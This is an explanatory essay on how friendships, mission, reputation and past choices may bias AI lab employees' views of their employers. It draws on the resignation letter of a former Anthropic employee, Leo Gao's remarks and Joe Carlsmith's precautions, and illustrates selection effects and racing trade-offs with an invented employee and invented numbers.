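# Social and identity stakes in AI lab employees' views of their employer

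## What AI lab employees have at stake besides pay

Social and identity stakes are the things other than money that a person could lose if a belief proves false, such as friends, self-image, reputation, and peace with past choices. Employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI have such stakes in their beliefs about their employer. Many of them took the job to do good, and they work among friends who did the same. If the company turns out to be harming the world, they could lose those friends and their self-image as well as a salary.

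AI lab employees' judgement of their employer matters to outsiders, who can see little of the company's work for themselves. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Seventeen expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If that happens, employees will be among the few people who know what the newest systems can do and how carefully their company handles them.

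### Frontier labs and the people who join them

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Field and colleagues use the term for five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Safety staff work to reduce the dangers of the models their company builds. Some study how to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend (alignment) or how it works internally (interpretability). Others write the company's rules for releasing models safely, or protect trained models' files from theft. Safety staff are a minority. Most lab jobs mainly help the company succeed and the technology advance, according to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good.

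People who fear AI but work for the companies building it usually reason that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so it had better be people who take the danger seriously. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with a pledge to make safety more central to the work, as Global News recounts. The 80,000 Hours guide lists what a responsible lab could do from the front of the field: run safety research on the best models, test its own systems for danger and warn the world, and set practices that rivals copy. Its example of a copied practice is Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, which ties safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities are. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents within about a year.

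The same guide gives the case against joining. Most work at a lab speeds up the technology and so leaves everyone less time to make it safe, and the lab could itself build the system that causes a catastrophe. Its overall recommendation is "it's complicated", and it tells those who do join to stay ready to quit. Someone who takes a safety job after reading this has made a moral bet, often in front of friends who know the arguments on both sides. (Plenty of lab employees came for the pay or the interest of the work, and the mission presumably weighs less on them.)

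### Two judgements about an employer

An employee who wonders whether the company is "good" may be asking whether the world is better off with it than without it, which depends heavily on what rivals would do in its absence. The employee may instead be asking whether the company acts safely enough, given what it is building.

A lab's overall effect depends on its competitors as well as its own conduct. A lab could take reckless risks and still improve matters if the company that would otherwise lead is more reckless. Even a lab that is careful with its own models could do harm overall by making every competitor hurry.

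Former employees have doubted both the conduct and the overall effect of their employers. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Zarkesh (2026) wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that losing confidence in Anthropic's overall effect was part of the reason for leaving.

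Two people still at Anthropic backed some of what Coxon wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, and added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more worried. So staff do not simply defend the company, but an employee can voice fear of AI and still believe the world needs Anthropic, because that fear is part of the reason the company gives for existing. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan comes closer to criticising the company's conduct. In what Nolan quotes, neither he nor Marks called the company's overall effect bad.

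### Ruth, an invented employee

Ruth, a hypothetical employee, does interpretability research at a frontier lab. Three years ago she turned down a university post to work there, telling her friends that a company this powerful needed worried people on the inside. She has also talked two former classmates into joining. To set money aside, this example assumes that she owns no shares and could earn as much elsewhere. Few real employees are in that position. 80,000 Hours describes pay so high, and so weighted towards those who stay, that some people leave later than they think they should.

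Ruth begins to suspect that her lab is making the world worse.

An AI lab employee's closest friends may be the colleagues she has lunch with most days. If she concludes that the lab does harm, she must also conclude that her friends are helping it do harm, and if she quits over it, she leaves them with her unfinished projects. Her loyalty to them therefore pushes her towards a favourable view of the lab. Loyalty to colleagues can have the opposite effect when a team falls out with its company. In spring 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping future AI under control, left over what they described as a lack of support. According to 80,000 Hours, the team had reportedly not received computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised it. An employee with friends on that team had a personal reason to think worse of OpenAI.

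Ruth's identity is also at stake. She thinks of herself as someone who works to prevent a disaster. If the lab is making the disaster likelier, that description is false, and she has no other to replace it. An identity built on the mission inclines her to approve of the lab's overall effect. How it affects her view of the lab's conduct is harder to predict, because a person who sees herself as the company's conscience may be the first to notice a skipped test. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic, held the work to a moral standard in a letter that Global News quotes, writing of seeing "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The mission also gives Ruth a motive to rate the danger of AI highly, whatever she thinks of her employer, since her work would matter less if the danger were small.

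Ruth's third stake is her standing in the AI safety community: the researchers, funders, forum writers and campaigners, inside and outside labs, who work on catastrophic risk from AI. The community disagrees about labs, so this stake gives her reasons both to stay and to leave. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of the community debates, calls the leading labs' work "net irresponsible". Among readers who agree, Ruth loses respect by staying and would gain it by resigning in public. Other members work at labs or send people to them, and she could lose their goodwill by publicly breaking with her employer. The community also has close ties to labs. 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

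Employees can also earn credit for some kinds of dissent without resigning. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* urges lab employees to use their influence, and holds up as an example the OpenAI staff who objected to the company's political activities and won clarifications and commitments from it. Employees who change their minds in the company's favour can lose trust. If Ruth had been a known critic of the lab and had come to think well of it after joining, some of her old allies would assume that the lab had bought her.

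Finally, if she stopped approving of the lab, she would have to admit a mistake. She would see the three years, the university post and the two classmates differently. The longer she stays, the more she would have to regret, so this stake pushes her to keep approving of the lab. If she resigned, it would push her to disapprove, because after giving up the job and the daily company of her friends, she would have a reason not to want to find out that the lab had been fine all along.

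### What staff believe, what they say and who they are

Suppose a survey finds that nine in ten employees at an AI lab call their employer good for the world. What they have at stake may have biased their beliefs. Some may be keeping quiet about their doubts. Or people who think the lab is harmful may never have applied.

Selection, meaning who chooses to work at a lab and who stays, can greatly raise approval of the lab among its employees without anyone changing their mind or lying. In an invented field of 1,000 qualified researchers, 300 think the lab does good and 700 think it does harm. Of those who approve, 60 per cent would accept a job there, compared with 5 per cent of those who disapprove. The lab ends up with 180 people who approve and 35 who do not, so approval is 84 per cent inside the lab and 30 per cent in the field. If 17 of the 35 doubters later resign, approval inside rises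 to 91 per cent. Each of the 180 may have excellent reasons for approving, but an outsider who counts them learns mostly about hiring and resignations.

Real labs select in this way to some degree. 80,000 Hours warns applicants that most managers and employees will speak honestly about the good the company does, but that they are "selected for their belief in the company's decisions". Field and colleagues found a related divide over AI that automates AI research. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the labs mentioned selection, with "deep believers" leaving universities for industry, and one described watching earlier objections fail. Sceptics answered that labs have investors to impress. Academics said that talk of runaway AI progress can get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Any of these could produce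 the divide. The interviews cannot show how much each contributes, because the sample was not random and included only seven current lab employees. The interviewers also did not ask whether the labs do good.

Staff's public statements are an even less direct guide to what they believe. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreements existed. Silence from people who left during that period is therefore poor evidence that they approved of the company.

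When employees speak up, it can also be hard to tell what they think of their employer. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented on a "deadly race", and Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace had shocked him even after three years of testing what AI can do. These worries look sincere and come from several companies. But Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, so an employee could sign without defying the boss. The statement blames competitive pressure rather than any particular company, and it doesn't ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. It is good evidence that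 many lab employees fear the speed of AI progress, but it reveals little about their views of their employers.

An anonymous survey would reveal doubts that employees hide. It would not correct for beliefs that their social and identity stakes have already biased, and it would still include only people who chose to work at the lab.

### Why a stake is not proof of bias

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered partly by the conclusion a person wants. It rarely feels dishonest. Suppose Ruth reads two reports on her lab, one damning and one flattering. She checks the damning one line by line, finds a real error and dismisses the report. The flattering one has an equally bad error, but she never looks for it. Her scrutiny of the damning report was fair, but the bias lies in checking one report harder than the other, which she has no particular reason to notice. Psychologists call motivated reasoning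 identity-protective cognition when it protects a person's membership and standing in a group.

A critic who knows about Ruth's friends and her mission may reply to her defence of the lab with a debunking argument, an argument that a belief deserves less trust because of what caused it. The critic would argue that Ruth's stakes caused her to believe the lab does good and would have done so even if it did harm, so her belief is weak evidence about the lab.

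Even if both premises hold, it follows only that her holding the belief is poor evidence that it is true. The belief may still be true, and any argument she offers for it has to be assessed separately. For example, a surgeon paid per operation has a stake in recommending surgery, but some of the surgeon's patients do need it.

The premises also need more support than the existence of a stake. Ruth thought the lab was worth joining before she had any friends there, so those friendships cannot have caused her original belief, though they may now sustain it. Her stakes do not all push her in the same direction, and listing them does not show which has the most influence. She may also know about them and try to correct for them. A stake does justify looking more closely at how she handles evidence. If she excuses a delayed safety test at her own lab but condemns the same delay at a rival, with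 no relevant difference between the two, that inconsistency needs an explanation.

### Three views of the stakes

One view is that attachment to colleagues and the mission distorts employees' judgement more than owning shares does, because shares are easier to give up than friends or a sense of purpose. A second view is that employees can recognise these pressures and still judge well, with the advantage of knowing the company from the inside. A third is that the labs' critics also have reputations, friends and past choices to protect, so examining motives does little to settle who is right, and people should argue about the labs' record instead.

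The disagreement depends partly on whether belonging to a group changes what people believe or only what they say, and on how much loyalty to colleagues, a mission and past choices slows a change of mind about an employer. It also depends on whether standing in the AI safety community pushes employees toward or away from a favorable view of their employer, and on whether an employee who knows about all these pressures, or an outsider listening to that employee, can correct for them.

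## The case that colleagues and mission distort staff judgement more than shares do

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to research how models learn to operate computers, and later led a team that built infrastructure for the company's researchers. He resigned in about August 2026. He still believes that Anthropic selects altruistic staff and that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, cares deeply about the world. But in a letter to former colleagues, published three months after he resigned, he wrote that a sincere wish to do good can help to bias people towards the lab they work for.

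### How distrust of rivals justifies the race

Zarkesh thinks people founded Anthropic because they believed the world is better off if those who build advanced AI understand its risks and will make sacrifices to avoid them. Anyone who trusts Anthropic more than its rivals then has an unselfish reason to want it ahead, and can more easily excuse a compromise on safety that keeps it there. Zarkesh became troubled by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might make the company fall behind.

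He sees the effect in Anthropic's changing strategy. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research (research that makes models more powerful) at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Now, he writes, it considers progress towards recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) desirable. It has also dropped a commitment to pause its own capabilities work under certain conditions even if rivals didn't pause theirs.

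Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. If its staff came to think better of OpenAI, they would have less reason to believe that racing OpenAI makes the world safer. Zarkesh worries that this gives the company "an institutional incentive to maintain a pessimistic view" of its competitors.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on that view. Suppose Ruth's lab would cause a catastrophe with probability 10 per cent if it led the field, and its main rival would do so with probability 30 per cent. By racing harder, the lab raises its chance of leading by 25 percentage points, but it also hurries everyone, which adds 3 points to the risk whoever leads. The better chance of leading removes a quarter of the 20-point gap between the two companies, or 5 points of risk, so racing makes the world safer overall. Then Ruth learns that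 the rival is more careful than she thought, and lowers its figure to 15 per cent. Now racing removes only 1.25 points of risk and still adds 3. In general, racing helps only if

d(q − p) > r,

where p is the risk if the lab leads, q the risk if the rival leads, d the lab's gain in its chance of leading, and r the risk that racing adds.

An employee with an honest estimate of q could use this calculation to reach the right answer. But good news about the rival counts against Ruth's own work, which gives her a motive to doubt it. Zarkesh says he felt this himself. He writes that it is "extraordinarily uncomfortable" for people "whose identities are so deeply rooted in altruism" to consider that their work may do harm, and he found that possibility harder to dismiss as he saw competitors come to share Anthropic's concerns.

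Zarkesh's main recent example is OpenAI's decision to publish the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and OpenAI suggested using it to track progress and help pace frontier AI development, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026). Labs guard such figures closely, and OpenAI had no assurance that its competitors would reciprocate, so Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch". Amodei then published a 4,033-word essay on pacing the frontier and gave the disclosure one sentence, according to 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026), a Chinese article about the letter.

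That sentence is weak evidence of bias, because someone with no grudge against OpenAI might have been just as brief. Zarkesh also concedes that OpenAI may expect to benefit commercially from a perplexity-based limit, and that perplexity is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do.

The distrust of OpenAI also predates the race it now helps to justify. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders neglected safety and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Amodei has long feared that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, would end up controlling the most powerful AI, and people at Anthropic joked that this fear was a kind of derangement, according to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of reporting by The Information. So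 the need to justify racing cannot explain why the founders first distrusted OpenAI, though it could explain why the distrust lasted or why later hires came to share it.

Amodei's essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks to all staff have established "a constellation of beliefs" at Anthropic, according to the Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026).

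### What Zarkesh noticed after he left

Zarkesh had doubts about Anthropic's effect on the world while he still worked there, so his stakes did not stop him from questioning it. But he says they kept him from seeing how far he was reasoning towards the answer he wanted, and that he didn't "fully appreciate the extent" of this until he left. He writes that biases are hard to recognise among intelligent and well-meaning people who share them.

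While still at Anthropic, he called its culture a "hive mind", according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), but he did not yet realise that its distrust of other labs might be turning its most important potential partners into enemies. After resigning, he had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists. He now thinks he was too prejudiced against Altman, though he still says Anthropic had historical reasons for its mistrust.

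Those conversations put Zarkesh among different people, but they also gave him new information, which should change people's minds whether or not they were biased before. He also had a resignation to justify. His account is good evidence that an employee can feel these pressures and miss part of their effect, but it doesn't show how many of his former colleagues are in the same position.

He credits Anthropic with publishing valuable alignment research, setting precedents for transparency and working with politicians on regulation. He also credits it with more recently bringing in external evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. By delaying the run, the company accepted some risk of falling behind, so the bar that worried Zarkesh is not impossibly high. He weighs all this against a faster race and poorer relations with competitors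 and China, and finds the company's overall effect hard to justify.

Anthropic gives another reason for staying at the front, which does not depend on its rivals being reckless. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which it shows that careful development can succeed commercially and so leads others to compete on safety. Employees who believe this should welcome signs that OpenAI is becoming more careful, because they suggest the plan is working. According to IT之家, Zarkesh replied that Anthropic has alienated the companies it hoped to influence and so can hardly lead them by example.

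When Anthropic team leaders Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly backed Jacob Coxon's warning in September, they were mostly agreeing that AI is dangerous. That does little to weaken Zarkesh's argument, because employees who think AI is more dangerous will care more about who builds it first.

*Pacing the Frontier* is a better counterexample. Its signatories, who numbered about 1,337 when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote about it, want labs to be able to slow down together. But they appealed to the US government, and a government-enforced slowdown requires less trust between labs than one the labs arrange themselves.

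### Distorted research judgement, seen from OpenAI

Zarkesh's argument may fit Anthropic better than other labs. According to Vesti.az's *«Они действительно боятся того, что создают»*, Coxon, who knew both OpenAI and Anthropic from the inside, found that many OpenAI staff had not yet grasped how dangerous the technology might be. People at Anthropic understood the danger better, and took it as a reason to build the most powerful AI before somebody else did. An OpenAI employee who has never thought hard about catastrophe has less need to think badly of Anthropic to justify going to work.

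Leo Gao of OpenAI described a wider set of pressures in August 2026. Gao claimed that working at a lab badly distorts the judgement of its safety researchers, and that researchers should count this as a drawback when they choose where to work.

Several of Gao's examples concern what a lab rewards. Safety researchers have an incentive to do work that also makes models more capable or that can go into a product. They have an incentive not to think too hard about how a method that works now might fail on much stronger systems. And they come to regard it as good when the company moves faster and wins, which Gao considers a particular problem at Anthropic. (Gao works for one of its competitors.)

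The rest of the list is about habits of thought. Lab researchers trust what they can see far more than abstract arguments, though Gao thinks the labs' online critics would benefit from doing this a little more. They tend to justify their work as a tiny improvement to something enormous, and so pass over more ambitious projects. They also overestimate how much insiders know and underestimate the importance of research done elsewhere.

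In the discussion that followed, someone compared this overconfidence to the effect of secret information that Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, once described in a warning to Henry Kissinger. Ellsberg said that people who gain access to secrets soon regard everyone without access as a fool. They take two or three years to learn how often the secrets are misleading, and by then they have stopped listening to outsiders. Another participant said this matched their own experience, but pointed out that most lab employees have been at a lab for less than two or three years.

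Friendship and mission do not explain everything on Gao's list. A researcher with no friends at work and no commitment to the mission would still be more likely to be promoted for a method that ships. That pressure has grown at OpenAI. Jacob Hilton, who did research there from 2018 to 2023, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that he was "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure, and suspects that staying insulated would be harder now. Gao's examples therefore support the claim that many things other than shares bias safety staff, but they don't show how much of that bias comes from attachment to colleagues.

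Gao also proposed checking for distortion by looking at how lab staff's predictions go wrong. In Gao's experience, typical employees often underpredict both how fast AI will improve and how alarmingly models will misbehave. Gao does not think this is a coincidence. Someone who wants their lab to be safe would find both errors comforting, since slower progress leaves more time and better-behaved models need less work.

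Plenty of people outside labs have also underestimated AI progress, though, as someone noted in reply to Gao. Academics, the more sceptical group in the interviews by Field and colleagues, may underestimate it more. If lab staff expect too little progress but most other experts expect even less, their jobs are unlikely to explain the error.

A fairer version of Gao's test would compare lab staff with outside researchers of similar experience. In January, both groups would give probabilities for events that anyone could check in December, such as a model's score on a hard test or a safety failure at a named company. If both groups missed the same events by the same margin, the error would be little evidence of a bias specific to labs. If OpenAI staff predicted Anthropic's failures well and OpenAI's badly, while Anthropic staff did the reverse, loyalty would be a much better explanation than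 general ignorance of AI. Gao's observation is based on personal experience, without such a comparison.

### Friends against shares

The direct comparison with shares comes from an exchange in November 2025. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and he planned to accept shares for the time being despite the conflict of interest. A reader asked why, because they thought anyone who has to judge whether a model is safe should make sure they wouldn't lose a fortune by deciding that it isn't.

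An Anthropic employee who held shares replied that the shares had little effect on their decisions. They had found it easy to pledge half of the shares to charity, and could not remember ever thinking about what the shares were worth when arguing inside the company for something that would cost it money. Social and professional surroundings seemed to distort their judgement vastly more. They guessed that the choice between living in Berkeley, where many AI safety groups are based, and living in San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI are, easily matters ten times as much as the shares.

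The employee later said these other pressures included the people around them, a secure, high-status job, reluctance to say something wrong or hurt someone's feelings, and the appeal of belonging to an inner circle that knows things others don't.

Another participant objected that people do not notice everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is poor evidence that money has no effect. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take the claim on trust. Admitting to loyalty is also less embarrassing than admitting to greed, so an employee with both biases would probably find the loyalty easier to notice and mention.

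Donations make money and mission harder to separate. Employees who intend to give their shares away have an unselfish reason to want the share price to rise. Anthropic strengthens that reason by matching their gifts. It matches three to one for relatively early employees, on up to half of their shares, and one to one for later employees, on up to a quarter. An early employee who gives $1 million in matched shares therefore sends $4 million to charity. Because colleagues plan to fund similar causes, the employee in the exchange reckoned that someone with no shares would still have 99 per cent as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed commercially. If that is right, employees who refused shares would remove their personal financial interest but almost none of their charitable interest.

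Colleagues can also pass on the influence of money. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post about work at leading AI companies, warns that long hours among people "paid like you are" make it harder for researchers to keep thinking clearly about safety. Ruth owns no shares, but the friends she has lunch with do, and she hears their opinions of the lab every day.

One participant in the exchange agreed that friends and colleagues probably compromise judgement more than shares do, and concluded that staff should both refuse the shares and plan how to resist their colleagues' influence.

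### Changing by degrees

People who advise against lab jobs often warn that employees will change slowly and without noticing. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said this warning assumes that new employees underestimate how much money, power and prestige will affect their beliefs. The commenter said it also assumes that they overestimate their influence on their colleagues and underestimate their colleagues' influence on them.

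Some arithmetic supports the second assumption. Whenever one person influences another, the influence given equals the influence received, so across a whole group people cannot, on average, influence others more than others influence them, even if nearly all of them feel that they do. A few senior people may be exceptions, but a newcomer among thousands of employees probably won't be.

Suppose Ruth's lab tests each new model for eight weeks when she joins. Under pressure from a rival, it cuts this to seven weeks, then six, then five, and no accident follows. Each time, she compares the new schedule with the previous one and decides that losing one week is tolerable. On her first day, she would have fought a cut from eight weeks to five. The shift Zarkesh describes at Anthropic, from doubts about doing capabilities research at all to enthusiasm for recursive self-improvement, would be a much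 larger example of the same process.

But people who learn from experience also change their minds gradually. If the five-week tests caught as many problems as the eight-week ones, Ruth was right to stop objecting. Her change of mind would look more like bias if nobody had checked, or if she still thought five weeks reckless at any other company.

### The argument in premises

1. Many lab employees took the job to do good, and have friends at work who did the same. This is observed, chiefly at Anthropic, where Nolan reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community.
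2. They justify building dangerous technology partly by the belief that others would build it less carefully. This is observed too: Zarkesh and Coxon both describe the belief at Anthropic.
3. Evidence that rivals are careful, or that their own lab does harm, therefore threatens their self-image and their friendships. This is inferred from the first two premises, and Zarkesh reports feeling the threat to his self-image.
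4. They give such evidence less weight than it deserves. Zarkesh observed this in himself, looking back. For everyone else it is inferred.
5. Their colleagues share the same beliefs, so few people correct them. Zarkesh observed the shared beliefs, but the lack of correction is mostly inferred.
6. These pressures distort judgement more than shares do. This is inferred, mainly from one employee's introspection and from the fact that people can sell shares more easily than they can replace their friends.

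Someone could accept the first five premises and still think that money matters more. A useful test would be to study people who lose daily contact with their colleagues but keep their shares, or the reverse. This would be more informative than comparing early employees with recent ones, because early employees tend to have both more shares and older friendships. Employees who leave a lab stop seeing their colleagues every day but usually keep the shares they have earned. If Zarkesh kept his, he had much the same financial reason to think well of Anthropic in November as in July, yet he thought worse of it. An employee who gave up all their shares, stayed in the job and then became more critical would be evidence that money matters more.

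The answer may also differ between employees. Anthropic now has more than 5,000, and Landymore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* that Amodei has worried that new hires are not there for the mission. The company's shares began trading publicly in November 2026, a year after the exchange about Carlsmith's shares, so employees can now look up the value of their holdings on any trading day. An engineer who joined this year for the pay, and whose friends all work elsewhere, could easily have more at stake in the share price than in the mission.

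## The case that staff can see these pressures and still judge well

Zarkesh grasped the full extent of these pressures only after leaving Anthropic, but Joe Carlsmith tried to prepare for them before he joined. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, the AI safety community's largest funder, where he led a team that studied how soon advanced AI might come and how dangerous it might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), published about two weeks before he started the job, he described how working for an AI company might distort what he thinks and says, and how he planned to guard against that. If such precautions work, outsiders can learn a good deal from employees who take them, because those employees also see the company from the inside.

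### Carlsmith's precautions

People absorb the opinions of those around them, and Carlsmith suspects that a lab may be something of an echo chamber. His main protection is that he had already worked out and published his core views about AI, so anyone can compare his later writing with them. He also planned to make an effort to stay in touch with people who see AI differently.

He also worried that the job would limit what he could say in public, so he agreed on terms with Anthropic beforehand. The company must approve anything he publishes specifically about his work on Claude. He can write about other subjects, including AI, without approval if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he keeps the communications staff informally updated. He still expected informal social pressure, confidential information and being busy to make public writing somewhat harder. If he couldn't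 do roughly the public writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

He intended to keep his lifestyle and financial commitments at a level that would leave him comfortable if he quit or if Anthropic's shares lost value. This is one way to follow 80,000 Hours' advice to stay ready to quit.

Outsiders might also take his joining as a sign that Anthropic deserves more trust than it does. He wrote the post partly to prevent this, by recording how far he endorsed the company. He offered no remedy for one worry, which was that Anthropic already employs so much of the AI safety community that it may encourage groupthink and make people less willing to criticise the company. He accepted that he was adding to this problem.

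### The shares he accepted

When a reader questioned his shares, Carlsmith agreed that they created a real conflict of interest. Shares might bias how employees read the evidence about safety, or lead those who read it correctly to put their own wealth first. Refusing the shares would go far towards solving this, he wrote, though someone afraid of losing a cash salary may also avoid making trouble.

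On the other side, he listed the money he could donate, along with security, the freedom to fund his own projects, help for his family and perhaps the cost of raising children. He said plainly that some of these reasons were not altruistic.

He was also unsure what rule should apply to everyone. Labs could remove this conflict by paying all their staff in cash. But if the community merely expected safety staff to turn down their shares, they would earn far less than colleagues who make models more powerful, and good researchers who care about both safety and money might choose that work instead. He planned to keep discussing his own shares with colleagues and friends, and to give them up if he later thought he should. Meanwhile, he noted, he would still have a conflict of interest, because he would receive the shares only if he stayed long enough, which makes it harder to feel as comfortable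 about quitting as he hoped to.

### When a change of mind is learning

Carlsmith declined to promise that his views would never move closer to those of his new colleagues. He didn't think he had strong enough reason to mistrust his future conclusions.

Suppose Ruth arrives at her lab believing that its safety tests are for show. During her first year, a failed test delays a launch by a month and costs the lab a large contract. Few outsiders hear about it. Her colleagues already thought the tests mattered, so if she takes this evidence seriously, she moves towards their view. If she had promised never to do that, she would have to ignore the kind of knowledge that makes an insider worth listening to.

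Learning differs from social influence in that a person who reasons well can't predict which way it will move her views. Suppose Ruth starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that her lab does more good than harm. She expects a reassuring first year with probability 80 per cent if it does, and 20 per cent if it doesn't. A reassuring year should then raise her estimate to 80 per cent, and a worrying one should lower it to 20. On her first day the two kinds of year look equally likely, so the average of her possible future estimates is still 50 per cent. If she expects that average to be higher, either she already has evidence that should raise her estimate today, or she expects something besides evidence to change her mind.

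If almost every new employee comes to think better of the lab, outsiders may have underrated it, or colleagues may have won the newcomers over. Asking the newcomers what they saw can help distinguish the two. Ruth can describe the delayed launch to a friend outside the lab, who can judge whether it should have changed her mind. If she can only say that people who don't work there wouldn't understand, the friend has nothing to judge. This test is harder to apply because some of the best evidence about a lab is secret.

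Carlsmith had heard that Anthropic's culture suffers from groupthink and from overconfidence about how far the company will put safety before money, and that its leaders are partly responsible. He found this hard to assess from outside and planned to see what he thought once he joined. Working at a company is a good way to learn about its culture, but if the groupthink is real, he will be judging it while exposed to it.

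### Precautions chosen by the person at risk

Carlsmith devised these precautions for a job he had already decided to take. Someone biased towards joining a lab might pick the precautions that make joining easiest. The most expensive precaution available to him was refusing the shares, which he put off.

His condition for leaving has a related weakness. He would leave if he couldn't do the public writing he wanted to do, but the job could change what he wants to write. An employee who no longer wants to criticise the company will never feel prevented from doing so. A commenter on Carlsmith's post raised a similar difficulty about recognising danger, arguing that people are so bad at measuring AI risk that it will rarely be obvious that humanity's survival depends on a particular decision, and that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the facts are that unclear.

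However, some precautions help whatever the motive for choosing them. Savings make it easier to quit, and other people can check a published record even if its author no longer wants to. Ruth could go further by letting outsiders judge whether she has changed. Before starting, she could write down what would make her resign, and ask three friends who disagree about the lab to compare her opinions with that document every year. How well this works would have to be tested, but it depends less on her noticing her own bias.

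### Candour about AI and candour about Anthropic

People tend to believe statements more readily when they go against the speaker's interest, and several in the post seem to. Carlsmith gave a double-digit probability that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He wrote that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this. He thinks neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find, which amounts to trying to "get lucky, or to get the AIs to solve the problem for us". He also thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to try to build superintelligence with today's knowledge.

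It is less clear that such statements hurt Anthropic. Newton (2026), who discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic, argued in *The AI safety vibe shift* that people should take AI companies' warnings seriously but can reasonably accuse the companies of marketing, shifting blame or trying to shape regulation to suit themselves. One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's shares thought that an employee with shares who argues for a costly safety measure is more persuasive inside the company, because colleagues know that the employee would lose money too. Outsiders, the participant thought, can't easily tell what is good for the business, so they see the shares only as a reason for suspicion.

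People who warn about AI can also view their employer favourably, as with the two Anthropic team leaders who backed Coxon's warning and stayed. So8res (2026) writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that lab leaders regularly pair such warnings with the claim that they can race more safely than their competitors. In September, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By So8res's account, Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not primarily about Anthropic, and Coxon denied this almost immediately. If that account is fair, Amodei was quicker to defend his company than to discuss the danger.

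Carlsmith also called Anthropic's former use of secret non-disparagement agreements bad, and thought a comment made on the company's behalf had given a misleading picture of them. There is some evidence that early investors believed Anthropic had committed to not pushing the frontier of AI. If it made that commitment and broke it, he wrote, people should trust its safety commitments less, although he thinks the company did sometimes make real sacrifices to hold back. He also thinks Anthropic may someday need to drop out of the AI race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. He was less critical of the changes to its responsible scaling policy, which he had not examined in detail and thought might well be reasonable.

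He still expected Anthropic to do more good than harm overall. He thought a leading lab could do useful things that others can't, such as studying dangerous behaviour in the newest models or arguing for regulation with special credibility, and that Anthropic was unusually likely to do them. He judged that this outweighed its contribution to the race, and he felt worse about the industry when he pictured it without Anthropic. But he was less sure than he would like to be, and he pointed out that the comparison has to include whatever Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He was also wary of any argument that relied on the company doing good at great cost to its business. A critic who suspects him of bias can examine each of these reasons without trusting him.

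Carlsmith added that it might be right for him to work at a company that does harm overall, provided that his own work there did good. He conceded that someone who joins a harmful organisation will by default help it do harm, but said the good done in a particular job can outweigh this. This belief gives him less to fear from concluding that Anthropic does harm, because he could keep his job, but it also means that the conclusion might not make him leave. He bases the belief partly on his intuition that safety researchers he knows at Anthropic and elsewhere were right to work there, and personal loyalty could easily influence that intuition.

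He wrote the post before his first day and showed it to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. It is therefore better evidence of what a new recruit can say than of what an employee will still say after years among colleagues.

### What he wrote from inside

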